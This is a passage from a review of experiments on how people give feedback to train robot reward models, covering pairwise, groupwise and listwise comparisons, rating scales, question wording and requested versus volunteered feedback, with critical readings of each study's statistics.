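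Accuracy on pouring and tool use improved by about 10% when the examples also showed how the reward should change from moment to moment. GVL generated ten candidate sets of these rewards for each pair of attempts, and the researchers kept one that agreed with the human preference. A person's single choice of the better attempt therefore helped produce a detailed label for the worse one.

The experiment supports the claim that real failures contain information these models lack, but Tian and colleagues did not train a reward model on those failures, use the improved scores to train a robot, or test RoboReward or Robometer. Robometer's training data already includes many real failures, but its constructed comparisons mostly teach it that a failure is worse than a success. To learn that one success is worse than another because the lid hit the bowl, it would need recordings in which someone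 had noticed the collision and rated the attempt lower.

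## Experiments on how many behaviours to show at once

Showing evaluators more behaviours at once can produce more data per judgement, since a ranking of six attempts implies 15 pairwise comparisons. It saves effort only if people can rank six attempts faster than they could compare enough pairs to provide the same information, and without making more mistakes. Even then, the extra comparisons may not improve the policy if they mostly repeat the same information. Experiments have measured data per minute, errors and how well the trained policies perform, but seldom all in one study, and often with a program instead of a human evaluator.

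### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface in which evaluators compare two groups of clips instead of two single clips. One side of the screen shows a map of all the clips from the current round of training. A program merges the clips with the most similar robot movements into clusters, then merges those into larger clusters. The map is a ring, with single clips on the inside and larger clusters further out. Clicking on a cluster selects everything in it. Coloured lines join clips that the evaluator has already compared.

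The two selected groups play on the other side of the screen. Before choosing the better group, the evaluator can remove clips that don't fit or move them to the other group.

Grey lines on the map suggest what to compare next. The program trains three reward models from different starting points and measures how much they disagree about each pair of clips. It then scores each pair of groups:

score = disagreement between the groups / (size ratio × disagreement within the groups)

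The size ratio is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller one. The highest scores therefore go to groups of similar size whose order is uncertain but whose members seem alike.

The researchers first replaced the evaluators with programs that judged by each task's true reward plus random noise. One program compared pairs of clips, another compared groups of up to eight clips suggested by the algorithm, and a third chose its own groups. The table shows the average final reward over five runs of 400 comparisons each.

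| Task | Pairs | Suggested groups | Self-chosen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

Self-chosen groups beat pairs on all six tasks. The paper reports an average gain over pairs of 69% for self-chosen groups, which is statistically significant, and 41% for suggested groups, which is not. These percentages appear to be differences on a rescaled score rather than ratios, because the reported gap between the two kinds of groups, 28%, is exactly 69 minus 41. In raw scores, self-chosen groups beat pairs by about 1% on MountainCar and GridWorld, and scored more than six times as high as pairs on Walker.

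Groups also produced more training data from the same number of comparisons. On average, a run yielded 400 training pairs with pairwise comparison, 690 with self-chosen groups and 1,209 with suggested groups. When the researchers used equal numbers of training pairs, suggested groups did significantly worse than pairwise comparison. Self-chosen groups still had the highest average, but their lead over pairwise comparison was no longer significant (p = 0.08). Grouping clips alone therefore helped by producing more training pairs, although each pair was less useful.

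The choice of groups mattered, since self-chosen groups clearly beat suggested ones when the amount of data was equal. But the program that chose them used every group's true average reward to spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best, which a person has to do by eye.

In the study with people, ten participants with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning taught the simulated hopper to move to the right. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface, in an order that varied between participants. They produced 86.7% more training pairs with the group interface than with the pairwise one. About 10.8% of the pairs from groups contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise interface. The policies trained from groups scored 1,043 on average, compared with 648 for the pairwise interface, and were better in seven cases out of ten.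 With so few participants, the difference is not statistically significant.

The study gives good evidence that grouping produces more data per minute, but only weak evidence that it produces better policies. The data were counted in training pairs, not decisions. If the groups averaged four clips, for example, 86.7% more pairs would represent fewer than half as many decisions. The task also suited grouping because the instructions told people to rank robots by distance to the right and use height to break ties, which is easier than deciding how much a toppled plate matters.

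### From groups to training pairs

The reward model still learns from pairs, so a program has to convert each judgement between groups into pairs. Suppose one group holds the clean success, the drop and retry, and the lift and drop, while the other holds the toppled plate and the attempt that never reaches the cup. The evaluator prefers the group of three. An earlier tool, CLRVis, would rank every member of the preferred group above every member of the other, which gives six pairs. Five are reasonable, but one ranks the lift and drop above the toppled plate, even though, of the two, only the toppled-plate attempt put the cup in the rack.

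Kompatscher and colleagues instead sample as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, here three, and include every clip at least once. When they used all the pairs, policies often got stuck in poor solutions. Sampling reduces repetition but not the error rate. If the program matches clips at random, one pair in six will still be wrong on average. The evaluator can prevent the error by moving the lift and drop to the other group before answering, but this takes time and the evaluator has to notice the problem.

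Choosing the wrong group does more damage than choosing the wrong clip, because with eight clips on each side, one wrong answer produces eight wrong pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues argue that wrong answers are less common with groups because misperceptions of single clips tend to cancel out, and the error rates in their study fit this. But misperceptions cancel out only if they are unrelated, so this doesn't help when an evaluator never notices toppled plates.

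The robot may also learn little from groups of behaviours that are easy to compare. If the only comparisons are between standing and fallen robots, and evaluators prefer the standing ones, the robot may learn to stand still. To learn to walk, it also needs less obvious comparisons, such as between crawling forward and lying still.

### Building a ranked list from pairs

Evaluators can produce a long ranking without seeing more than two clips at a time. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called LiRE, which inserts clips into a list one by one. The evaluator first compares each new clip with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the upper half if the new clip is better or the lower half if it is worse. This continues until the clip has a place or the evaluator judges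 it equal to one already in the list. Adding an eighth clip to a list of seven takes at most three comparisons.

With LiRE, 100 answers rank about 47 clips and imply roughly 1,100 pairs. Comparing 100 separate pairs would cover 200 clips but give only 100 pairs. LiRE therefore covers less variety but provides much more information about how each clip relates to the others. A ranked list also gives some indication of how much better one clip is than another, which a single comparison does not. This is because the scores have to fit many comparisons at once, and clips far apart in the ranking get clearly different scores.

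Choi and colleagues tested this on recordings of eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program that answered according to the true reward. With 500 answers per task, the average success rate was 75% for LiRE and 40% for a standard reward model trained on separate pairs. Part of this gain came from LiRE's new formula, which uses a clip's total reward as its strength, whereas the Bradley-Terry model uses the exponential of the total. On three tasks where the researchers separated the two changes, lists alone added 7 to 16 percentage points, the new formula alone added 1 to 27, and both together added 29 to 45.

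The researchers also varied the length of the lists while keeping the total number of answers at 500. The table gives success rates in per cent on two tasks, all using the new formula.

| Answers used for each list | 1 (separate pairs) | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 37 | 59 | 54 | 65 | 71 | 67 | 78 |
| Pulling a lever | 70 | 70 | 70 | 93 | 93 | 96 | 99 |

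Longer lists generally helped, but one wrong answer in a long list can put many pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a new clip is better than all 15 clips in the list, but the evaluator wrongly places it below the eighth. Even if every later answer is correct, the clip ends up directly below the eighth, so its order is wrong relative to eight clips. Evaluators are less likely to make such a mistake when clips differ that much, and an error between two similar clips moves the new one only slightly. In the lever task, training on lists with 30% of answers flipped at random still produced a better policy than training on separate pairs with no errors.

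LiRE's success rate with lists on the button task fell to about that of separate pairs as the researchers made the program treat larger differences as ties. How well LiRE works with people may therefore depend on how small a difference they can see.

The only human evaluator in the study was one of the authors, who gave 200 answers for each method on one task. The success rate was 78% with lists and 38% with separate pairs. With the new formula, these rates were 91% and 43%. Each answer was still an ordinary comparison, so the list method should not strain evaluators' memory. But every question depends on the previous answer, which makes it hard to divide one list among several evaluators.

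### Lists of three, four and five

LiRE shows that connected comparisons are useful, but not whether a judge should see several items at once. In August 2026, Katkuri and colleagues tested lists of three, four and five items on simulated robot tasks. The judge was a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than a person, and it ranked still images by how much progress they showed.

In each round of training, the model judged either four pairs or four lists. To separate the effect of the list from that of the loss, the researchers collected lists in the same way for two sets of runs, then used the full Plackett-Luce loss for one set and the version that splits rankings into pairs for the other. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

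| Items shown and loss | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3, full ranking | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4, full ranking | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5, full ranking | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

The lists of five gave the reward model ten times as many comparisons per round as the single pairs, but success rates were not consistently higher with the lists. On the drawer task, the best result (92%) came from another pairwise method, in which the model analysed the two images before choosing between them.

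Katkuri and colleagues found neither loss consistently better. The largest gap, 26% against 7% for lists of five on the button task, was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Choi and colleagues also tried both losses and got better results from the pairwise one in most cases. Katkuri and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect, because they had only five runs and the results varied widely. Their experiment also can't show how people would cope with longer lists, because it used a vision-language model, which doesn't get tired or bored.

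### People ranking six attempts

In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people ranked six attempts at a time by clicking on videos from best to worst. The Stanford researchers wanted to learn several sets of preferences from rankings that were not labelled with the set they came from. In one experiment, 24 people judged a simulated spacecraft. Before each ranking, the researchers told them to favour either soft landings or staying in the air, but did not give the algorithm that instruction. In the other, 26 people worked in pairs to judge videos of a real robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf was for fruit but was already full, the top one was for cooked meals and the bottom one held toys.

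The choice of six has a mathematical basis. Pairwise answers can't always separate such mixtures, a limit related to the theorem on pairs and triples described earlier. If each set of preferences follows a Plackett-Luce model, rankings of K items are enough to separate M sets when

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means factorial. Six is the smallest K that guarantees two sets can be separated, and eight is enough for six sets. The formula gives a sufficient length, so shorter lists may sometimes work.

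The study tested how to choose the items in each set that people ranked. Every set had six items, so the study did not compare rankings with pairs. Each person or group ranked 15 sets that an algorithm had selected as informative and 15 random sets, and the researchers checked how well the resulting models predicted ten further rankings. For the spacecraft, nine or ten selected sets worked as well as 15 random ones, which is about 35% fewer. For the banana task, about 10% fewer were needed.

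### Choosing questions that people can answer

The most informative comparison for an algorithm may be between two behaviours that look the same to a person. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. To split the range in half, the robot could ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but hardly anyone could give one.

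Volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, tries to rule out as many possible preferences as it can. The researchers proved that a question that shows the same attempt twice gets the highest possible score under this method. In practice, the search for questions often misses this useless one and stops at a better one.

Their alternative chooses the question with the highest information gain:

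information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences

The subtracted quantity is high when evaluators would have to guess. In the cup task, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to evaluators minding fumbling more and minding toppled plates more, and that evaluators choose the attempt they prefer 95% of the time when they can see a difference. The table gives the result in bits for three questions.

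| Attempts shown | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if preferences were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical clean successes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean success and lift and drop | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Drop and retry and toppled plate | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

When the evaluator compares the nearly identical successes, they can only guess, so the robot learns nothing. They can easily compare the clean success with the lift-and-drop, but the robot can already predict their answer. The robot learns what this evaluator cares about only from their choice between the drop-and-retry and the toppled plate.

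Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Participants answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings, and in both simulations they said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart. They also preferred the driving and throwing behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. Both methods always showed two attempts at once, so these improvements came from choosing the attempts better.

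The same criterion can determine when to stop. The robot should stop asking once no remaining question is worth the time or other burden of answering it. In principle, this could also set the length of a list, but only if the designer knows how much longer people take with each extra item.

Even the best pair of attempts may reveal little if the surroundings offer no choice. A delivery robot can't learn whether someone minds it crossing grass if there is no grass nearby. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the algorithm design the scene as well. The algorithm samples several preferences that the person might have and plans the best route for each. It then picks the two routes with the highest information gain and searches for a layout of terrain or objects that raises the gain further.

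In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per method on each of two tasks. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics, so there was a correct reward to compare with. The table shows medians. Workload is the score on the NASA-TLX questionnaire (lower is better), and ease of choosing is rated from 1 to 7.

| Method | Correlation with correct reward, coffee | Correlation, delivery | Workload | Ease of choosing |
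|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random attempts in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Attempts based on the current best estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

The differences in accuracy were significant, except for CRED's lead over random attempts on the coffee task. In simulation, random attempts in random scenes had been competitive with CRED on the delivery task, but real participants found them harder to interpret. Simulated evaluations leave out this difficulty, so they can make a way of choosing questions look better than it is.

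### Whether the robot seems to improve

With information gain, the motions the robot shows don't get better as it learns, which is a drawback for people who expect to see progress. The algorithm is most uncertain about attempts that it scores equally. As its estimate of the person's taste becomes accurate, these become attempts that the person also finds about equally good, and they are often mediocre.

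*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with CMA-ES, an optimisation method that samples new motions around a current favourite and moves the favourite towards whatever the person ranks highly. With CMA-ES, the motions improve but often look too alike to rank reliably. The paper's combined method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many samples around the favourite, sorts them into clusters and shows the motion at the centre of each cluster. The options stay visibly different as they improve.

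Fourteen people used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to express emotions, ranking three motions at a time. They rated how much the robot adapted and how easy it was to teach, both from 0 to 8, and then ranked the methods from 2 (best) to 0 (worst).

| Method | Adaptation | Ease of use | Average rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
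| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than both alternatives on adaptation and overall preference, and significantly higher than CMA-ES on ease of use. These scores are participants' opinions of the teaching, and the study did not measure how accurately the robots learned their preferences. In the researchers' simulations of four robot tasks, information gain recovered preferences slightly more accurately than CMA-ES-IG. So the method people most enjoy using may not learn the most from each answer, although people who see no progress may stop answering sooner.

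### What longer lists cost the evaluator

Longer lists may strain memory, because an evaluator has to remember the first attempt while watching the last. Dennler and colleagues limited their lists to three for this reason, citing research on working memory, but did not test other lengths. Participants in their pilot study wanted to refer back to earlier motions, so the researchers added a box for saving a favourite. Myers and colleagues kept all six videos on screen and let people restart them together. They warned that much longer lists might take too much time, but their results do not include how long people took.

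Participants in the study by Kompatscher and colleagues rated the group interface as harder to use than the pairwise one, and the participant with the best policy called the group interface "more cognitively demanding". Errors did not increase, but the sessions were short and the participants were experts. Tung and colleagues measured workload with a standard questionnaire, but only for pairwise comparisons.

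People may also rank the best and worst attempts carefully and rush the middle. This is another assumption, because neither Myers and colleagues nor Dennler and colleagues report accuracy by position in the list. If someone ranking six attempts correctly identifies the best and the worst but orders the other four at random, nine of the 15 implied pairs will be correct and the other six will each have a 50% chance of being wrong. On average, 20% of all the pairs will be wrong. The Plackett-Luce model would give the random choices in the middle as much weight as the careful choice of the best attempt. Asking only for the best and the worst would give the same nine correct pairs without the six random ones.

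## Experiments on the question asked and the answer scale

Evaluators who watch the same attempts and notice the same things can still give different answers when the question changes. Researchers have varied the answer format, the number of grades, and the wording and timing of the question, often with only a few participants.

### Ratings against rankings

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same conclusions. They used 500 pairs of answers that Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote in response to a range of instructions. Thirteen online workers graded answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw both answers in a pair and chose the better one or "equal". The researchers pooled three workers' verdicts on each item, then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer graded 5 beat one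 graded 4 and equal grades made a tie.

The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its tables show that this figure is for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that judged similar pairs.) The table gives the share of all pairs in each combination.

| Result from ratings | Direct choice: equal | Direct choice: first better | Direct choice: second better |
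|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. A tie against a winner is a mild conflict, because two answers can both deserve a 6 while one is slightly better. Rounding may also have created some of the ties. The researchers rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number when they measured agreement between workers, and they may have done the same here.

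The low rate of reversals overstates how well the two formats agree, because both produced a winner in only 41.5% of pairs. In about a third of those, the winners were opposite. If the ratings had been unrelated to the choices, with each result as common as in the table, about 33% of pairs would have matched and 20% would have reversed. The actual figures, 40.6% and 14.2%, are only moderately better.

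The change of format may not have caused most of this disagreement, since different people gave the ratings and the choices. Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth worker's direct choice with the majority of the other three, scoring a match as 1 and a half when only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Agreement averaged 62.7%. Scoring the table in the same way gives 63.1%, so changing both the format and the people produced about as much disagreement as changing the person alone. The comparison slightly disadvantages single workers, because a pooled verdict should be steadier than one person's choice. A better baseline would be the agreement between two separate panels of three that used the same format.

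Two further results suggest that format does matter, though neither shows how much. When annotators rated both answers side by side, their ratings conflicted with ratings given to each answer separately on 58% of 500 pairs, even though the scale was the same. GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs both by rating the answers and by choosing between them, and its ratings matched its choices in only 42% of pairs, with 8.9% reversed. Because the same model made both sets of judgements, differences between annotators can't explain that mismatch.

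The workers' explanations show how a reversal can arise. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the second, which told a small story, and one of them found the first "kind of boring in comparison". The workers who graded the answers separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, because the second broke more of the instructions. Here grading drew attention to the instructions, while comparing drew attention to the differences between the answers. But the paper's abstract says people favour dense answers when rating and accuracy when comparing, so it is unclear which format makes people stricter.

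Reversed pairs were only slightly closer in quality. Their ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 for pairs where both formats gave the same winner.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They had too few human judgements for this, so they used GPT-3.5's. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model selected the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

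| How people judged the result | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The researchers conclude that each format favours the model trained on the same kind of data. The human judgements support this only for direct choice, because the lead of 0.7 points under ratings is too small to mean much. The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge and the researchers used a different network for the reward models. The model trained on ratings then won 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings and lost 43.9% to 47.3% under direct choice. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so any bias it had in one format would affect both training and testing.

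The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings to comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the different loss functions don't explain it. A developer who trains and tests a robot with the same kind of question may therefore overestimate the improvement, and could check by also testing with a different kind.

### The number of grades

More grades let evaluators express more, provided they can apply them consistently. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method that Kharyal and colleagues later tried to improve with R4. The algorithm adds up the rewards it predicts for each clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then divides this range into one band per grade. For a clip with rescaled total R, the probability of the grade whose band runs from b₁ to b₂ is proportional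 to

exp(−k(R − b₁)(R − b₂))

This is highest in the middle of the band, and k sets how quickly it falls off. The algorithm places the boundaries so that each band holds as many clips as the evaluator assigned to that grade. If a strict evaluator calls one clip in ten "good", the top band holds a tenth of the clips.

With only two grades and a boundary at b, the formula simplifies to P("good") = σ(k(R − b)), which is a success classifier whose boundary adjusts to the evaluator. If k is 30, a clip with R 0.1 above the boundary has a 95% chance of being graded "good".

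In White and colleagues' main study, 20 people with no experience of the tasks trained simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person worked on one task and spent 30 minutes rating single clips as "good" or "bad" and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds. People made 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison involves two clips, so they judged more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute. Each rating or choice carries at most one bit, so rating gives more information per minute if "good" and "bad" are about equally common. This advantage could disappear early in training, when nearly every clip is bad.

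Participants found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating, and felt more successful when rating, but they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

Policies trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. For the running robot, the averages were similar, but one of the seven participants got a final score below −10 with ratings, while the other runs usually ended above 20. Ratings consistently produced higher scores among the three most successful participants, but selecting participants by their results leaves out such failures. The study measured speed, workload and the resulting policies, but not how many answers were correct.

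Everyone in the study used two grades, so it did not test finer scales. To test those, White and colleagues had one author rate the running robot with two to eight grades and train three policies for each number. Three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. The researchers suggest that with too many grades, it is hard to say what each one means. In simulations with error-free ratings, more grades helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one, perhaps because the thresholds between grades were poorly suited to it. The best number of grades therefore seems to depend on the task and on where the thresholds fall.

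Finer scales may also be noisier. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), Yu, Aronson and colleagues collected binary feedback on a robot task from one group of online workers and numerical grades from another. Workers who gave grades were less consistent when they labelled the same behaviour again, but the researchers conclude that grades still benefit learning "when properly handled". These findings are compatible because grades of 7 and then 8 for the same attempt are inconsistent but still carry more information than two thumbs-ups.

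Kharyal and colleagues saw similar variation in their user study. The eight participants often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar true rewards, yet policies trained on their ratings were almost as good as those trained on simulated ratings. Some of this variation may reflect things people care about but the true reward ignores, such as a clumsy gait, rather than error.

One way to keep scores consistent is to give evaluators something to compare with. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four earlier attempts and their scores beside each new one. The algorithm picks two with the closest predicted rewards and two with the most similar movements, and evaluators can correct the old scores during training. With about 300 scores, users trained a simulated robot arm to press a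 button. The experiment compared these users with a scripted teacher and with the true reward, so it does not show how much the earlier attempts helped.

Researchers can also ask people how strongly they prefer one attempt over another. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users answered by moving a slider between two attempts. Robots learned significantly better from the slider than from plain choices between the two, both in simulation and with real users. Users found plain choices slightly easier and, to the researchers' surprise, did not feel that the slider let them express more.

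Finer scores also help evaluators decide which of two finished policies is better. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical test that lets evaluators stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test needed fewer trials with progress scores than with success labels. For example, if neither of two robot arms ever racks the cup but one always lifts it, evaluators can tell them apart within a few trials using progress scores, but never using success labels.

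### Wording and training

A question such as "Which do you prefer?" leaves evaluators to decide what to judge. An evaluator comparing the clean success with the drop and retry might see a tie if they look only at the result, but would choose the clean success if they look at how the arm handled the cup.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the wording could steer people towards the basis for judgement that an algorithm assumes. They taught online participants a delivery game in which a vehicle lost 1 point per move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Three groups of nine people then compared the same pairs of short paths, but each group answered a different question:

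- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral question.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to make people judge by partial return, the points collected within the clip.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to make them judge by regret, how far each decision fell short of the best one.

The researchers knew the game's true reward, so they could calculate how well each model predicted the answers. The question about immediate outcomes moved answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but this shift was not significant. People already judged partly by regret when they answered the neutral question, which left less room for a shift.

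In a second version of the game, the vehicle could enter tunnels that sent it to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. Groups of ten answered the neutral question, the one about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The last question was meant to make people consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. Neither rewording produced a significant shift towards its target, but the "start with" question produced an unintended significant shift towards regret (p < 0.05). A designer who rewords a question should therefore check which criterion people use to answer it.

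The significance tests treat each answer as a separate observation, although every person gave dozens. With nine or ten people per group, one or two who read the question unusually could affect the result.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two stronger interventions. In the first, they showed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback. Some trained participants then judged paths in the same game, and others judged paths in a new game with a spaceship and different rewards.

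To test the effect on learning, the researchers divided the answers into training sets of various sizes and fitted a reward function to each. They counted how often the best policy for each reward function scored at least 90% of the way from random play to perfect play. The table compares each intervention with a control group. The verdicts in the last column come from inspecting graphs, not from a statistical test.

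| Intervention | Intended basis | People (control) | Shift in answers | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 39 (42) | significant | better |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 43 (42) | significant | better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 (10) | significant | worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 (10) | significant | better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 (10) | significant | better |
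| Training, new game | Regret | 10 (10) | none | better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 (9) | significant | better |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 (9) | not significant | better |
| Rewording, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 (10) | not significant | better |
| Rewording, game with tunnels | Regret | 10 (10) | not significant | mixed |

Training changed answers more reliably than rewording the question did, but the researchers also reworded the question to match the training, so part of the effect may come from the wording. Training people to judge by regret did not carry over to the new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is hard to calculate and these participants reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

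People who follow the algorithm's assumptions more closely do not always produce a better reward. People trained on partial return in the same game followed that model closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers were worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from partial returns, even when people judge by them. Regret training did not change people's answers in the new game, yet the learned rewards still looked better, which suggests that comparisons of learned rewards are noisy.

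People who are shown a score do not always follow it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's total reward above the video, as a reference for close calls. In those cases, most still preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. Participants in the delivery game had learned that the aim was to earn points, which may have made them more willing to follow the scores.

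Evaluators may also change their answers if they know how those answers will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes went against their own judgement to teach a norm to a system they believed they were training.

### Requested and volunteered feedback

A system can ask people for a judgement at set moments or let them give one whenever they want. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two methods at the German Aerospace Center. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sorted crates in a simulated workshop for up to 15 minutes. A humanoid robot brought the crates and took them away, and its path crossed those of two other robots.

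Everyone answered the same question, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?", with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Another 23 could open it whenever they liked by pressing a button. Afterwards, they all completed questionnaires about how safe they had felt, how much control they had and how demanding the work was.

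| | Requested | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |

People gave fewer answers when they volunteered them than when they were asked, but they gave more negative ones, about 1.2 per person compared with 0.6. By the entropy formula given earlier, each requested answer carries at most 0.37 bits, because 93% were positive, and each volunteered answer at most 0.76 bits, because 78% were. The upper limit per person is therefore about 3.4 bits for requested answers and 4.0 bits for volunteered ones.

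Volunteered feedback also matched how safe people said they had felt more closely than requested feedback did. Each one-unit rise in the normalised safety score multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9 for volunteered feedback and by 1.07 for requested feedback. The size of this difference is uncertain, but its 95% interval excludes zero.

The evidence about physical danger is much weaker. The researchers calculated a threat score, 1 divided by the time to collision, and took its highest value in the five seconds before each answer. They suggest that volunteered feedback is more sensitive to safety violations than requested feedback, but the interval for this difference includes zero. The estimated difference is also in the opposite direction, since requested answers were slightly less likely to be positive when the threat to the participant was higher, while volunteered answers hardly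 changed.

Coroiu and colleagues found no clear difference in workload and concluded that requesting feedback yields more data without extra effort. However, the interval for workload is wide, and they compared time per answer. People who answered nearly twice as often presumably spent more time answering in total.

The researchers mention two other possible reasons for the many positive answers to requests. The question appeared just as the robot finished a job, when people may have been inclined to approve. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always "sufficient", even when it felt too small. A question such as "Did the robot come uncomfortably close?" might have drawn more complaints from both groups. Because requests followed a fixed schedule, the experiment can't separate the effect of who starts the exchange from that of when it happens.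 A system that asked straight after a near miss might do as well as one that relied on volunteered feedback.

When feedback is voluntary, silence is also ambiguous. The researchers excluded four of the original 48 participants because they gave no feedback, but a robot in a real workshop would have to learn from such people, or at least work beside them. Counting silence as approval improved learning in the Pac-Man study described earlier, but someone busy sorting crates may not have noticed the robot. Coroiu and colleagues did not train a robot on either kind of feedback, so it remains unknown whether a robot would learn more from five volunteered answers than from nine requested ones.

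### One overall judgement or several specific ones

To give a single overall judgement, an evaluator must notice every relevant event, remember it and decide how much it matters. Specific questions separate these steps. They seem most useful when the outcome doesn't show what happened along the way. For example, Navasardyan and colleagues found harm, a retry or both in 38.9% of successful recordings. Their 0-to-5 grade, introduced earlier, deducts points for harm and retries, so the drop and retry scores 4 and the toppled plate scores 4.5.

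If the evaluator notices the drop but not the second grasp, the score for the drop and retry rises to 4.5, the same as for the toppled plate. A person who notices neither and compares the drop and retry with the clean success would call them equal, although they differ by a full point on this scale.

The rule can also give odd results. Suppose the arm lifts the cup, then drops it off the counter and breaks it. The attempt earns 2 points for reaching half the milestones, but loses 2 for the severe harm and 1 for the unrecoverable failure. The total is −1, but any attempt that makes progress gets at least 1, so the final score is 1. The attempt that never reaches the cup scores 0, so the rule rates it below the one that breaks the cup. The researchers adjusted the weights after people commented on sample scores, and they note that safety-critical uses may need different weights.

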